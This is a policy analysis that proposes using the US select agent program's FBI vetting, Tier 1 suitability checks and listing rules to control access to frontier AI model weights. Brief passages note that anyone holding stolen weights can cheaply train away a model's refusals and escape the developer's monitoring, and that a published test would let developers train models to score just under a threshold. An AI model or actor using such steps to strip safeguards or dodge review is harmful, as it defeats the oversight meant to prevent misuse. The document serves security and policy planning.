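# Select agent security rules and FBI vetting as a model for controlling access to AI model weights

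## How the select agent program divides security between government and laboratory

Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the United States government lists as potential severe threats to public, animal or plant health. The list includes anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus, ricin and several dozen more. With narrow exceptions, a laboratory that wants to keep one must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs jointly with the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS).

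The FBI checks the records of each person who asks for access to select agents, and CDC or APHIS uses that check to decide whether to grant it. The laboratory, called a "registered entity" once it registers, builds and runs the physical protection. If it holds the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, it must also make its own judgment about whether each person can be trusted. Federal inspectors then check the laboratory.

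Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, face a comparable problem because many of their staff need to work with model weights, which could do great damage in the wrong hands.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They take enormous amounts of data and computing power to produce, but far less to use. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

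A 2024 study by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, examined how developers could protect weights. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but needs the model's architecture (the structure of the network), which he may be able to infer from the weights. He also needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. These are 2024 prices for models that have since fallen well behind the frontier, but weights are worth stealing because running a stolen model costs so much less than making one.

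Stealing the weights also lets the thief avoid the developer's supervision. A developer that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy that runs on someone else's machines.

Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them. The original stays in place, so an inventory check would show nothing missing, and the thief can make further copies before anyone notices. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The two were a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Once weights are public, guarding any particular copy is pointless, so access controls do not help with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. However, frontier weights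 run to terabytes, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to spot or block.

RAND also proposed a scale of five security levels, which grades a developer's protection by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

- SL1 stops amateurs.
- SL2 stops professional attackers who go after easy targets.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 stops the routine operations of the leading state cyber agencies.
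- SL5 stops the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Insider threats first appear at SL3, so vetting employees starts to matter at roughly that level. The levels are based on expert judgement rather than measurement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government specialists and security staff at frontier developers, and reported that the interviewees sometimes disagreed significantly.

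### How the pathogen rules grew

Congress built the select agent system in stages. In 1995 an Ohio man obtained plague bacteria by mail order from a culture collection. Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, and CDC began to register laboratories that shipped or received listed agents. The rules covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax had no duty to report it if it shipped none.

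In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened 17 others. The FBI later attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory who had authorised access to the bacteria. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed that October, made it a crime for a "restricted person" to possess select agents and defined the term by a set of categories, such as people under indictment for a serious crime. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then required registration for possessing and using select agents, not just for shipping them, and made the Attorney General responsible for checking people against the categories.

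CDC issued its first rules under the new law in December 2002. Science advocates focused first on the cost. Brickley reported in *Sweeping controls on select agents* that the rules would affect more than 1,500 institutions and cost each of them between $23,400 and $730,400 to implement in the following year. In November 2003, CDC and APHIS had to start issuing provisional registrations and provisional access because the Attorney General needed more time to finish the checks, according to a later Federal Register notice. A similar scheme for AI companies would probably face comparable compliance costs and vetting delays in its first year.

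For the next decade, the federal rules mainly screened out people in prohibited categories. They did not require laboratories to assess whether a person with a clean record could be trusted to work alone with agents such as anthrax. That changed after President Obama signed Executive Order 13546 in July 2010, which told the agencies to identify the most dangerous agents for extra protection. CDC's rule in the Federal Register (2012) created Tier 1 for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or for devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents now had to assess people before giving them access and keep monitoring them afterwards. The Agriculture Department's companion rule, published in the Federal Register as *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial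 Review and Republication* (2012), put the foot-and-mouth and rinderpest viruses in Tier 1 but no plant pathogens.

The list has been revised since then, but the security duties are nearly the same. In January 2024, CDC proposed a broad revision in the Federal Register (2024) that covered the list, registration and Tier 1 security. Its final rule that December, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), addressed only the list and left the other proposals to a separate action. The rule added Nipah virus to Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. As of 18 August 2026, *Select Agents and Toxins* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online text of the regulations, showed no amendment to the security section later than January 2017. The 2012 design, with some later edits, is therefore still in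 force.

### One scientist's route to the freezer

A university might hire a microbiologist to work on *Yersinia pestis*, the plague bacterium, which is a Tier 1 agent. The university would already hold a certificate of registration, which lasts at most three years and covers specific agents and activities at one physical location.

The process starts with the Responsible Official, the person at the university who answers for its compliance. This official has passed the same FBI check the scientist will face, and the regulation requires the official to have a physical presence at the site, "not merely a telephonic or audio/visual" one. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, the official adds the scientist to the university's registration by submitting APHIS/CDC Form 1 to APHIS or CDC, whichever leads for that university, and the agency sends back a unique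 identifying number for the scientist. At this point, the university has chosen whom to put forward and the agency has learned the scientist's name and the work the university plans, but nobody has assessed either the scientist or the work.

Next the scientist fills in form FD-961, the FBI's *Bioterrorism Preparedness Act Entity/Individual Information* (2023). The five-page form covers aliases, Social Security number, every state of residence since the age of 18, and citizenships held or renounced. Nine questions correspond to the statutory disqualifiers, and an applicant who answers yes or unsure to any of them must attach an explanation. Lying on the form is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison. A local law enforcement agency takes the scientist's fingerprints on two cards.

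The Responsible Official then reads and signs the form, certifying that it is complete and legible and that the applicant has properly addressed the nine questions. The signature does not vouch for the applicant's character. Because the official reads the form, the university sees whatever the scientist has admitted, including any drug use or past conviction. The hospital mails medical records directly to the FBI.

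The form and fingerprints go to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in Clarksburg, West Virginia, not to CDC or APHIS. The group's security risk assessment is only an electronic records check. Analysts search criminal, immigration, national security and other records to see whether any of the prohibited categories applies to the scientist, but they don't interview former colleagues or neighbours. The FBI keeps checking the scientist's details against its records for as long as the scientist stays in the program, so it can still find a later arrest.

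If the FBI receives the form before a scientist coming from abroad has reached the United States, the immigration search finds no record of legal entry, and the FBI classes the scientist as a restricted person.

The FBI reports its result, and CDC or APHIS makes the decision. That agency must refuse a scientist who falls into one of the statutory categories. It may also refuse, limit or later revoke access if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organisation, or of acting for a foreign power. It may do the same if it finds this necessary to protect public health and safety. A refused scientist has 180 days to appeal in writing. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 4,210 approvals and 18 restricted persons. Four of the 18 appealed, and none succeeded.

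The university needs only the government's decision, and nothing in the health department's regulations entitles it to see the FBI's file. For an ordinary select agent, the government's approval would settle whether the person can be trusted. Plague is a Tier 1 agent, so the university must also carry out a suitability assessment and judge for itself whether to trust the person with it. The regulations require the university to have a procedure for this but say very little about what the procedure should find. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* (2012) advises designing the assessment around the conditions at the site and notes that federal, state and local employment and privacy laws still apply. The university may start its assessment before the FBI has finished, as long as both checks are complete before access begins.

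The university can turn away a scientist whom CDC has approved, but it cannot admit one whom CDC has refused. The government and the university also rely on different evidence. The FBI can search national security records that employers cannot see, but it does not see how the scientist behaves at work. The university can learn about that from supervisors, colleagues and references.

Some information passes between the government and the laboratory, most of it to the government. The Responsible Official must tell CDC or APHIS immediately when the university ends someone's access, and give the reasons. The university's security plan must include a way to alert law enforcement to suspicious activity that may be criminal. Federal officials can also demand the suitability program's records. Outside these cases, a concern about a colleague can go unreported to the government for years.

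Before the first entry, the scientist completes training in security and biosafety and, because plague is in Tier 1, enrols in an occupational health program. From then on, the university logs each entry by name, date and time. The government's approval lasts at most three years, after which the scientist has to apply again. The suitability monitoring has no end date, and the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance* suggests continuing it through annual performance reviews, access reviews and criminal record reviews.

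### Ordinary and Tier 1 duties

The table lists the main duties in the health department's regulations. The Agriculture Department's regulations, published in the eCFR, set parallel duties for Tier 1 agents.

| Subject | Every registered entity | Added for Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving people | CDC or APHIS approval after the FBI check, for three years at most | Suitability assessment by the laboratory before access; continuing monitoring; self-reporting and peer reporting |
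| Responsible Official | Physical presence at the site; yearly inspection of every registered space | Procedures for sharing information with the laboratory's safety and security staff |
| Entry | Continuous escort for unapproved people wherever they could reach an agent; locked storage; separation from public areas | Out-of-hours entry only with the Responsible Official's specific approval; controls on visitors, their property and vehicles |
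| Barriers | Protection in proportion to risk, with no set number of barriers | At least three barriers, one of them monitored; only approved people pass the last |
| Alarms and response | Procedures for removing and reporting suspicious people | Intrusion detection wherever nobody is present; responders within 15 minutes, or barriers that hold until they arrive |
| Information systems | Authenticated users, role-based access, protection against malicious code, regular patching, backup measures | Nothing further |
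| Incident plan | Written plan for theft, loss, release and security breaches; yearly drill | Procedures for alarm failure and for notifying law enforcement of suspicious activity |
| Training | Before entry or within 12 months of approval, whichever is earlier; yearly refresher | Yearly briefing on insider threats |
| Health | Biosafety plan | Occupational health program for everyone with access |
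| Records | Inventory, entry log and list of approved people; three-year retention | Nothing further |

For most of these duties, the laboratory must achieve a required result but chooses the method in its own written plan, which must be based on a risk assessment of the site. For several of the ordinary duties, the laboratory may also substitute other measures that give equal or greater security. The specific numerical requirements are mostly in the Tier 1 column.

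Smallpox virus is subject to stricter security rules than the rest of Tier 1. Anyone with unescorted access to it needs a Top Secret security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, not just a records search. The site needs four barriers, including a perimeter fence, and a trained security force available at all hours. The program therefore already has a level at which the federal government investigates the person instead of leaving that to the employer, but it reserves that level for the two forms of this one virus.

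The row on information systems should worry an AI developer, because Tier 1 status adds no requirements there. That is reasonable for pathogens, which cannot be stolen over a network. A laboratory's computers matter because they run the door locks and hold the inventory. But weights exist only on computers, so a developer that copied the Tier 1 column unchanged would add barriers, alarms and staff briefings on insider threats without making its weights any harder to steal over a network.

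### The size of the program

At the end of 2024 the program had 230 registered entities, including 119 registered for Tier 1 agents. CDC was the lead agency for 193 of the 230 and APHIS for the other 37. In all, 8,902 people had approved access, or about 39 per registered entity. Inspectors made 196 visits during the year.

That is far below the 1,500 institutions in Brickley's report, and the total has mostly drifted down since 2015. It may have dropped again after January 2025, when three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock, came off the list. These were the agents that CDC-led laboratories most often registered, and some of those laboratories may have had no other reason to stay registered.

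The select agent program has mostly overseen institutions that, unlike AI companies, do not compete to bring products to market. In 2024, academic institutions made up 36 percent of registered entities, state and local government laboratories 29 percent, and commercial firms only 17 percent.

In one respect, however, pathogens are a better precedent for weights than most of what governments guard, because they can be copied. Someone who steals a trace of a bacterial culture can grow more of it, and the vial it came from will look as full as before. The record-keeping rules reflect this. Laboratories account for toxins by quantity, in units such as milligrams, but for living agents in long-term storage by the container. In 2024 the program received no reports of theft and nine of loss. One laboratory later recovered its missing material, and the other eight cases resulted from poor record-keeping.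 This is a good record, but it is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because inventories would still be correct after the theft of a few cells. Security therefore depends heavily on who is allowed access to the agents.

Model weights have the same property to a greater degree, and they are also harder to guard physically. A microbiologist has to enter a particular room to reach the freezer, while engineers at a frontier developer reach weights through software, often from somewhere else. Could the same division of labour govern access to frontier weights, with the government vetting each person, the company judging that person's suitability and securing the site, and inspectors checking the company?

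## Finding the legal authority to require vetting

A laboratory working with anthrax cannot opt out of the FBI check, because Congress made it a crime to keep the bacteria without registering. No federal statute requires a frontier AI developer to register its weights or submit its staff for vetting. A similar vetting requirement for weights would therefore first need a legal basis.

### Why laboratories comply

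Under the U.S. Code, someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. So does anyone who transfers an agent to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. A restricted person who knowingly possesses an agent faces up to ten years. Unauthorised possession of smallpox virus carries at least 25 years.

The vetting duty comes with registration. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, which Congress enacted in 2002, requires a registered laboratory to limit access to people with a legitimate need and to send their names to the government. A parallel statute, the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, covers threats to animals and plants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk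 assessments*, a laboratory may not give anyone access without approval. The FBI also checks whoever controls a private company that registers, which according to the eCFR means anyone who owns at least half of the company or manages its work with select agents.

A laboratory that breaks the regulations risks a civil fine. Congress set the maximum at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Inflation adjustments have since raised these limits to $435,272 and $870,549, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalty adjustment and table*. The Federal Select Agent Program can refer serious cases for a fine, such as when a laboratory knowingly submits false information or keeps failing to fix a problem.

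The government can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration. The laboratory must then immediately stop using the agents, secure them and follow official instructions on what to do with them. The Code of Federal Regulations gives it 30 days to appeal under *Administrative review*, but keeps a revocation in force until the appeal ends.

These sanctions would need adjusting for a frontier developer. The largest fine is about 1 percent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, so it would hardly matter. A suspension would shut down the company's main product if "use" included running the model for customers, so officials would probably hesitate to order one except in an emergency. An AI statute would need something in between, such as much larger fines, or an order that stops the company from giving access to more staff while the service keeps running.

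The criminal law also depends on a list in separate regulations, and its reference to that list can become outdated. From 2004, the crime of possession by a restricted person covered agents listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of CDC's rules. Section 73.5 now contains exemptions, not a list. Congress fixed the reference in 2019 by citing the whole of part 73. A statute on weights would probably rely on a list that changes much more often, so it should refer to the list as a whole from the start.

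### What the government has tried with AI developers

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, after putting off an earlier signing because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The order lets developers voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government review before release (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). The final text forbids agencies to treat this arrangement as a licensing, preclearance or permitting system, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. An agency therefore can't use the order to make vetting a condition of developing or releasing a model.

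The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued three days later, does mention vetting. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Trump addressed the memorandum to the FBI director, among other officials, but did not tell the FBI to form these partnerships.

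The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and it is unclear whether any help with vetting resulted. An agreement could exist without the public knowing. In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the government's new process for advanced AI remained confidential.

The government did compel a developer once that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even inside the United States, because the law treats such a release as a "deemed export" to that person's own country. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that Anthropic suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees because it could not screen users by nationality, and that the department lifted the requirement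 on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. The department lifted it only for those two models, so it could impose the same requirement on another developer.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It provides for outside auditors, but a company that ignores it breaks no law.

In October, officials began to talk about enforcement. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the administration's new AI task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, said on 12 October that the government should be able to verify companies' safety claims and pursue enforcement, MeriTalk reported. Neither report describes a plan to vet employees.

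### Four possible routes

| Route | Who must comply | Could the FBI run the checks? | Review for a rejected person | Time to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Anyone in the United States who holds listed weights | Yes, if Congress authorises it | Appeal to the agency, then court | A year or more after enactment, on the 2002 precedent |
| Export licensing | Companies that release controlled models to foreign people | Unclear; the Commerce Department decides on the licence | Very limited | Days to impose, much longer to license each person |
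| Contract conditions | Companies that want federal business | Unclear, outside work that already needs a security clearance | Whatever the contract provides | The next contract or renewal |
| Voluntary agreement | Nobody | Unclear; other agencies have the task | None guaranteed | As soon as both sides agree |

The FBI column is uncertain for three of the routes because the bureau's authority to vet laboratory staff is narrow. The 2002 statute requires the Attorney General to search federal databases for the "sole purpose" of determining whether a person falls into a listed category, and it covers only names submitted through the select agent system. The FBI could use the same staff and methods for AI developers, but it would need another legal basis for the searches. NSPM-11 does not provide one because agencies must carry it out under existing law.

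### A statute on the select agent pattern

Congress could make it a crime to possess listed weights without registration, and require registered developers to submit the names of people who need access. These rules would apply even to a company that sells nothing to the government and employs only Americans. The crime of transferring select agents to an unregistered person would also work well for weights, because it would cover an employee who knowingly sends a copy to an outsider.

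The pathogen statute also gives a rejected person a fairly strong right of review. The health secretary must reconsider the refusal on request, and the person can then challenge the result in court. But the secretary may rely on evidence the person never sees if disclosure could compromise national security or an investigation. The court may do the same if the government sufficiently justifies the secrecy, and it can let the government provide a summary instead of the original documents. Someone an intelligence agency suspects of working for a foreign power may therefore have to answer an accusation without knowing its source. This matters more for AI developers than for most laboratories, because foreign espionage is one of the main threats to model weights.

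The weak point of relying on a new statute is speed. Congress passed the 2002 Act about eight months after the anthrax letters. CDC published its interim rules six months later, and the agencies were still issuing provisional approvals in November 2003, 17 months after the Act. An AI statute might take longer to pass without a comparable attack, especially because the administration opposes broad AI regulation.

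The law would also need a plan for people who already have access. In 2002, the U.S. Congress told the health department to phase in its rules in a way that minimised disruption to ongoing research. A frontier developer could not suspend its engineers while the FBI vetted them, so the statute should allow provisional access from the first day and set an end date for it.

A statute could also solve a problem with state law. Many frontier developers are headquartered in California, where an employer who commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose its nature and scope, obtain written permission and let the candidate request a copy. In Senate testimony cited by Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, said these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. An employer would not want to give a suspected spy the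 company's counterintelligence assessment. Congress could override the state rules for a few sensitive jobs. Alternatively, the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, much as a laboratory learns the decision on a scientist without seeing the FBI's file.

### Export licences

One large advantage of export controls is that the government can impose them immediately. The Anthropic letter took effect without new legislation, and the episode was over in 18 days. If officials learned of a serious espionage threat at a developer, export controls would be the fastest way to compel the developer to act.

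But export controls are a poor way to vet a workforce. They would do nothing about an American insider such as Bruce Ivins, because American employees need no licence. Because they cover every foreign person, they also treat a researcher from Canada the same as one with close ties to a hostile government, at least until each has a licence.

Each licence application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the person will pass the technology on. They may attach conditions, such as a technology control plan (the company's written procedures for who may see what). The employee cannot work with the controlled technology while the application is pending. Nationals of some partner countries can avoid this process through licence exceptions, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. A rejected employee has little recourse, because the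 Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most licensing decisions from ordinary court review.

### Conditions in government contracts

An agency that buys AI services could require the seller to vet everyone with access to the weights. The terms might resemble those of a programme from August 2026 that enlists private companies for cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, under contracts with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security. *Cyber Offensive*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, lists personnel background checks and adequate facility security among the entry requirements. Companies may also have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they can lose if they break the contract. A frontier developer's bond would have to be far larger to have any effect.

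NSPM-11 adds some pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that those policies will become contract requirements. But the policies mostly concern how the government buys and uses AI, and none mentions vetting a developer's staff, so an agency would have to write that term itself.

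A developer can also refuse the terms. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Klare notes that many agencies kept using Claude, and according to an analysis from Fudan University, a federal court issued an injunction against the designation. The dispute was about how the military could use the model, and a developer might agree to vetting more easily. Still, it shows that a large AI company may accept the loss of government business, and that courts may limit how much pressure the government can apply.

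The person the company turns away is not a party to the contract. Unless the contract sets up an appeal, the employee would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### Voluntary agreement

A willing company could ask for help with vetting now, under NSPM-11. This would be most useful for the few employees who can copy raw weights, since the government may know about foreign intelligence contacts that no employer could discover. It would also give the company and the government some experience with vetting before Congress passed a law on it.

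The agencies would have to settle questions the memorandum leaves open, including who searches which records and whether the company must follow the resulting advice. An employee would have no guaranteed right to challenge that advice, because the memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that agreed to an appeal process in advance would treat its staff more fairly than the government requires.

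### Compulsion and the industry's objections

The main argument for making vetting mandatory is that thieves can choose their target. If four developers vet their staff and a fifth with equally capable models declines, a foreign intelligence service will try to recruit someone at the fifth. Voluntary agreements and contract conditions both leave this gap. Congress left a similar gap in the 1996 pathogen rules, which covered only transfers. Kupor made a related point about safety testing: "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies".

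The industry's best-documented objection concerns foreign staff. According to press reports that Just Security cites, administration officials floated a plan to bar foreign employees at American developers from frontier models, and industry pushback kept it out of the June executive order. The companies had good reason to resist, because a ban could send many foreign researchers to competitors abroad, including in China, which actively recruits them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, estimated that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

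This objection is strong against a ban on foreigners but much weaker against individual checks. The select agent rules exclude some foreign nationals, mainly those from countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, but leave most others eligible. The program turns away very few of the people it checks. A check designed to find foreign influence would probably exclude a larger share of AI researchers, but still far fewer than a ban would.

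The objection that vetting would delay hiring is harder to answer. A company that must wait months for a new researcher to start may lose that person to an overseas rival, and the administration has repeatedly cited competition with China as a reason to avoid burdensome rules. Congress could delay fewer hires by requiring checks only for people with access to the most dangerous weights. Voluntary vetting could start with the same group while Congress debates a statute, though the developers that most need it might be the last to sign up.

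## Deciding which weights to control

If Congress limits vetting to people who work with the most dangerous weights, someone has to decide which weights those are. The select agent program faced a similar choice in 2010, when its list had 82 agents and toxins and no top tier.

### How the government chose the Tier 1 agents

The 2010 executive order that led to Tier 1 also directed the agencies to consider shortening the list. According to the order's text, republished on the site CustomsMobile, the cost and complexity of compliance had raised concerns about discouraging legitimate research.

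The order created an advisory panel with members from 15 federal departments, agencies and offices. The Federal Experts Security Advisory Panel's *Recommendations Concerning the Select Agent Program* (2010) explains how more than 60 federal specialists scored all 82 agents against 20 criteria. They worked in six groups. Five of these each took a type of agent, such as toxins or plant pathogens, and the sixth covered intelligence, security and law enforcement. The agents recommended for Tier 1 generally had these features:

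- They could cause mass casualties or devastating economic damage.
- They spread easily.
- A small dose was enough to infect someone.
- Someone had tried to turn them into weapons, or intelligence pointed to current interest in doing so.

The panel made the final selection after a working group discussed the scores. The panel's chapter on the subject gives no scores or cut-off, so an outsider can't check why one agent reached the top tier and another just missed it.

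In November 2010 the panel recommended ten agents and left out botulinum toxin, an extremely potent nerve poison. Seven weeks later, after receiving more information from the intelligence agencies, it added the toxin and the bacteria that make it. In 2024 the health department proposed removing the bacteria from Tier 1 but dropped the idea after public comment, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

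The panel also recommended removing 19 agents from the list, along with six toxins once other controls were in place. It looked for agents that rarely kill or are hard to produce in large quantities, and for animal diseases already established in the United States. The agencies took only some of this advice. Slides from NCABR (2015), a biomedical research association in North Carolina, show that Flexal virus and the Shiga toxins came off the list. But goat pox, sheep pox and T-2 toxin are still on it, and so is the SARS virus, which the panel had advised against listing.

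The Federal Select Agent Program's *HHS and USDA Select Agents and Toxins* (2025) has 63 entries, of which 15 are in Tier 1:

- **Bacteria:** the agents of anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders and melioidosis; a strain of *Bacillus cereus* that causes an anthrax-like disease; and the *Clostridium* species that make botulinum toxin
- **Viruses that infect people:** Ebola, Marburg, Nipah and the two forms of smallpox
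- **Livestock viruses:** foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest
- **Toxins:** botulinum neurotoxins

Twelve of the 15 were on the panel's final list. The agencies added rinderpest, Nipah and the *Bacillus cereus* strain themselves.

Some of the panel's criteria would work for weights. The most obvious is the potential for mass casualties or economic damage. A low infectious dose is roughly equivalent to a thief needing little skill and computing power to do harm with the model. Interest in weaponisation corresponds to evidence that foreign intelligence services want a model or that criminals already misuse it. Communicability would not help distinguish between models, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, so every model would score the same.

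### The two-year review

Federal law requires the agencies to review and republish the list every two years. In practice, they start a new review within two years of finishing the last one, according to the Agriculture Department's final rule in the Federal Register (2024). A review can therefore take much longer than two years. The agencies published their first notice for the latest review in 2020, and its changes took effect on 16 January 2025.

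That review removed the three *Brucella* species, African horse sickness virus and a fungus-like pathogen of crops from the list. APHIS (2024) said the removals should allow more institutions to do safe research that would help control the diseases these pathogens cause. If that is right, keeping them on the list for so long slowed useful research.

### Ways out of control

A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened, or "attenuated", strain of a listed agent. It must provide scientific evidence, and officials must find that the strain poses no severe threat. According to the eCFR, the exclusion takes effect as soon as officials notify the laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* includes weakened strains of Ebola virus and plague bacteria, so even some Tier 1 agents have versions that anyone may hold without registering. Other weakened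 strains remain on the list, such as the Pasteur strain of anthrax, an old vaccine strain that is a select agent but is not in Tier 1.

An excluded strain becomes controlled again if anyone restores or enhances its virulence, for example by putting back a missing gene. The government excluded it based on evidence about the weakened form, and that evidence no longer applies once someone reverses the change. Without this rule, a laboratory could legally obtain a harmless strain and rebuild the dangerous one without registering.

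A developer might seek a similar exclusion for a model that it has trained to refuse dangerous requests. The government should not grant it, because someone with the weights can usually train the refusals away for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to make. A better candidate would be a model that never learned the dangerous material because the developer left it out of the training data. Even then, officials should have testers try to restore the capability, and exclude the model only if this takes nearly as much work as building it from scratch. They would need to be stricter than they are with pathogens, because a developer could publish the weights after winning an exclusion, and returning the model to control would then achieve very little.

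Small quantities of toxins are also exempt. A scientist who directs a project may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, 1,000 milligrams of ricin or 10,000 milligrams of T-2 toxin without meeting the usual requirements. Anyone who transfers these amounts must still record who received the toxin and confirm that the recipient has a legitimate need for it. Living agents have no quantity exemption, presumably because they can multiply.

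A single complete copy of a model's weights is also too much. A quantity limit could work for fragments, since a small part of a large model usually won't run by itself. But an employee who copied 2 percent of the weights each week would have the whole model in less than a year. The limit should therefore apply to everything a person has ever copied, not just what they hold now, and it should count together any fragments that colleagues could combine.

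The third exception is for clinical laboratories. A hospital that finds plague bacteria in a patient's blood sample does not have to register, because it did not set out to possess a select agent. Instead, it must secure the sample, report it immediately, and destroy it or transfer it to an authorised laboratory within seven days. The deadline is 30 days for botulinum toxin and some other toxins.

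A website that discovers stolen weights in a customer's upload, or a security firm that finds them while investigating a breach, would be in a similar position. Making it a crime for them to possess unregistered weights would discourage them from looking. But seven days is far too long for something that people can copy in hours. The website should have to block access at once, report the discovery the same day and delete the weights after investigators have preserved the evidence. Outside testers who ask for the weights should register instead, because they know in advance what they will receive.

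### Where to draw the line

The simplest test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and rescinded that May, controlled exports of unpublished weights for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer can estimate this number before training, so it can determine whether the rule applies without asking the government and secure the weights from the first day.

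Compute is an unreliable measure of what a model can do, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less of it. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models each year. Any measure of size has a similar problem. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by the Commerce Department agency, pointed out that people were generating child sexual abuse material with models far below the government's threshold of 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

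Testing a model's capabilities is closer to what the 2010 panel did. Officials could designate any model that can find and exploit serious software flaws without expert help, or that would give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. However, nobody can fully test a model before it exists, so a developer that waited for the results before securing the weights would leave dangerous ones poorly protected until then. The results also depend on how hard the testers try. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a model's performance varies with the tools and software around it, and that developers acknowledge the limits of their tests. A company that wanted to avoid vetting its staff would have little reason to test thoroughly, so someone else should run the tests used to designate models.

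The government can also designate models by name, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This makes clear which models the rule covers. But the department's letter came three days after Fable 5 launched, according to RUSI. A list of names also would not cover a new model until someone added it. Naming works for select agents because dangerous new pathogens appear rarely, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

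The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), takes another approach, though only for a voluntary review. It directs agencies to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development, which partly solves the timing problem.

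The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that officials planned to review only the top American models.

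Some secrecy is reasonable. Semafor's columnist argued that the review gives the government early knowledge of offensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. A published test would also help developers train models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and proposes bringing in independent federally funded research centres to assess models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that narrow criteria could leave gaps. The order already has one gap, because it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

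*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a simple compute or capability threshold so that developers know when to expect a review. Export rules have worked this way for decades, with public limits on encryption key length, for example. The pathogen rules also offer some support. The panel changed its mind about botulinum toxin because of unpublished intelligence, but laboratories could still see the toxin on the final list.

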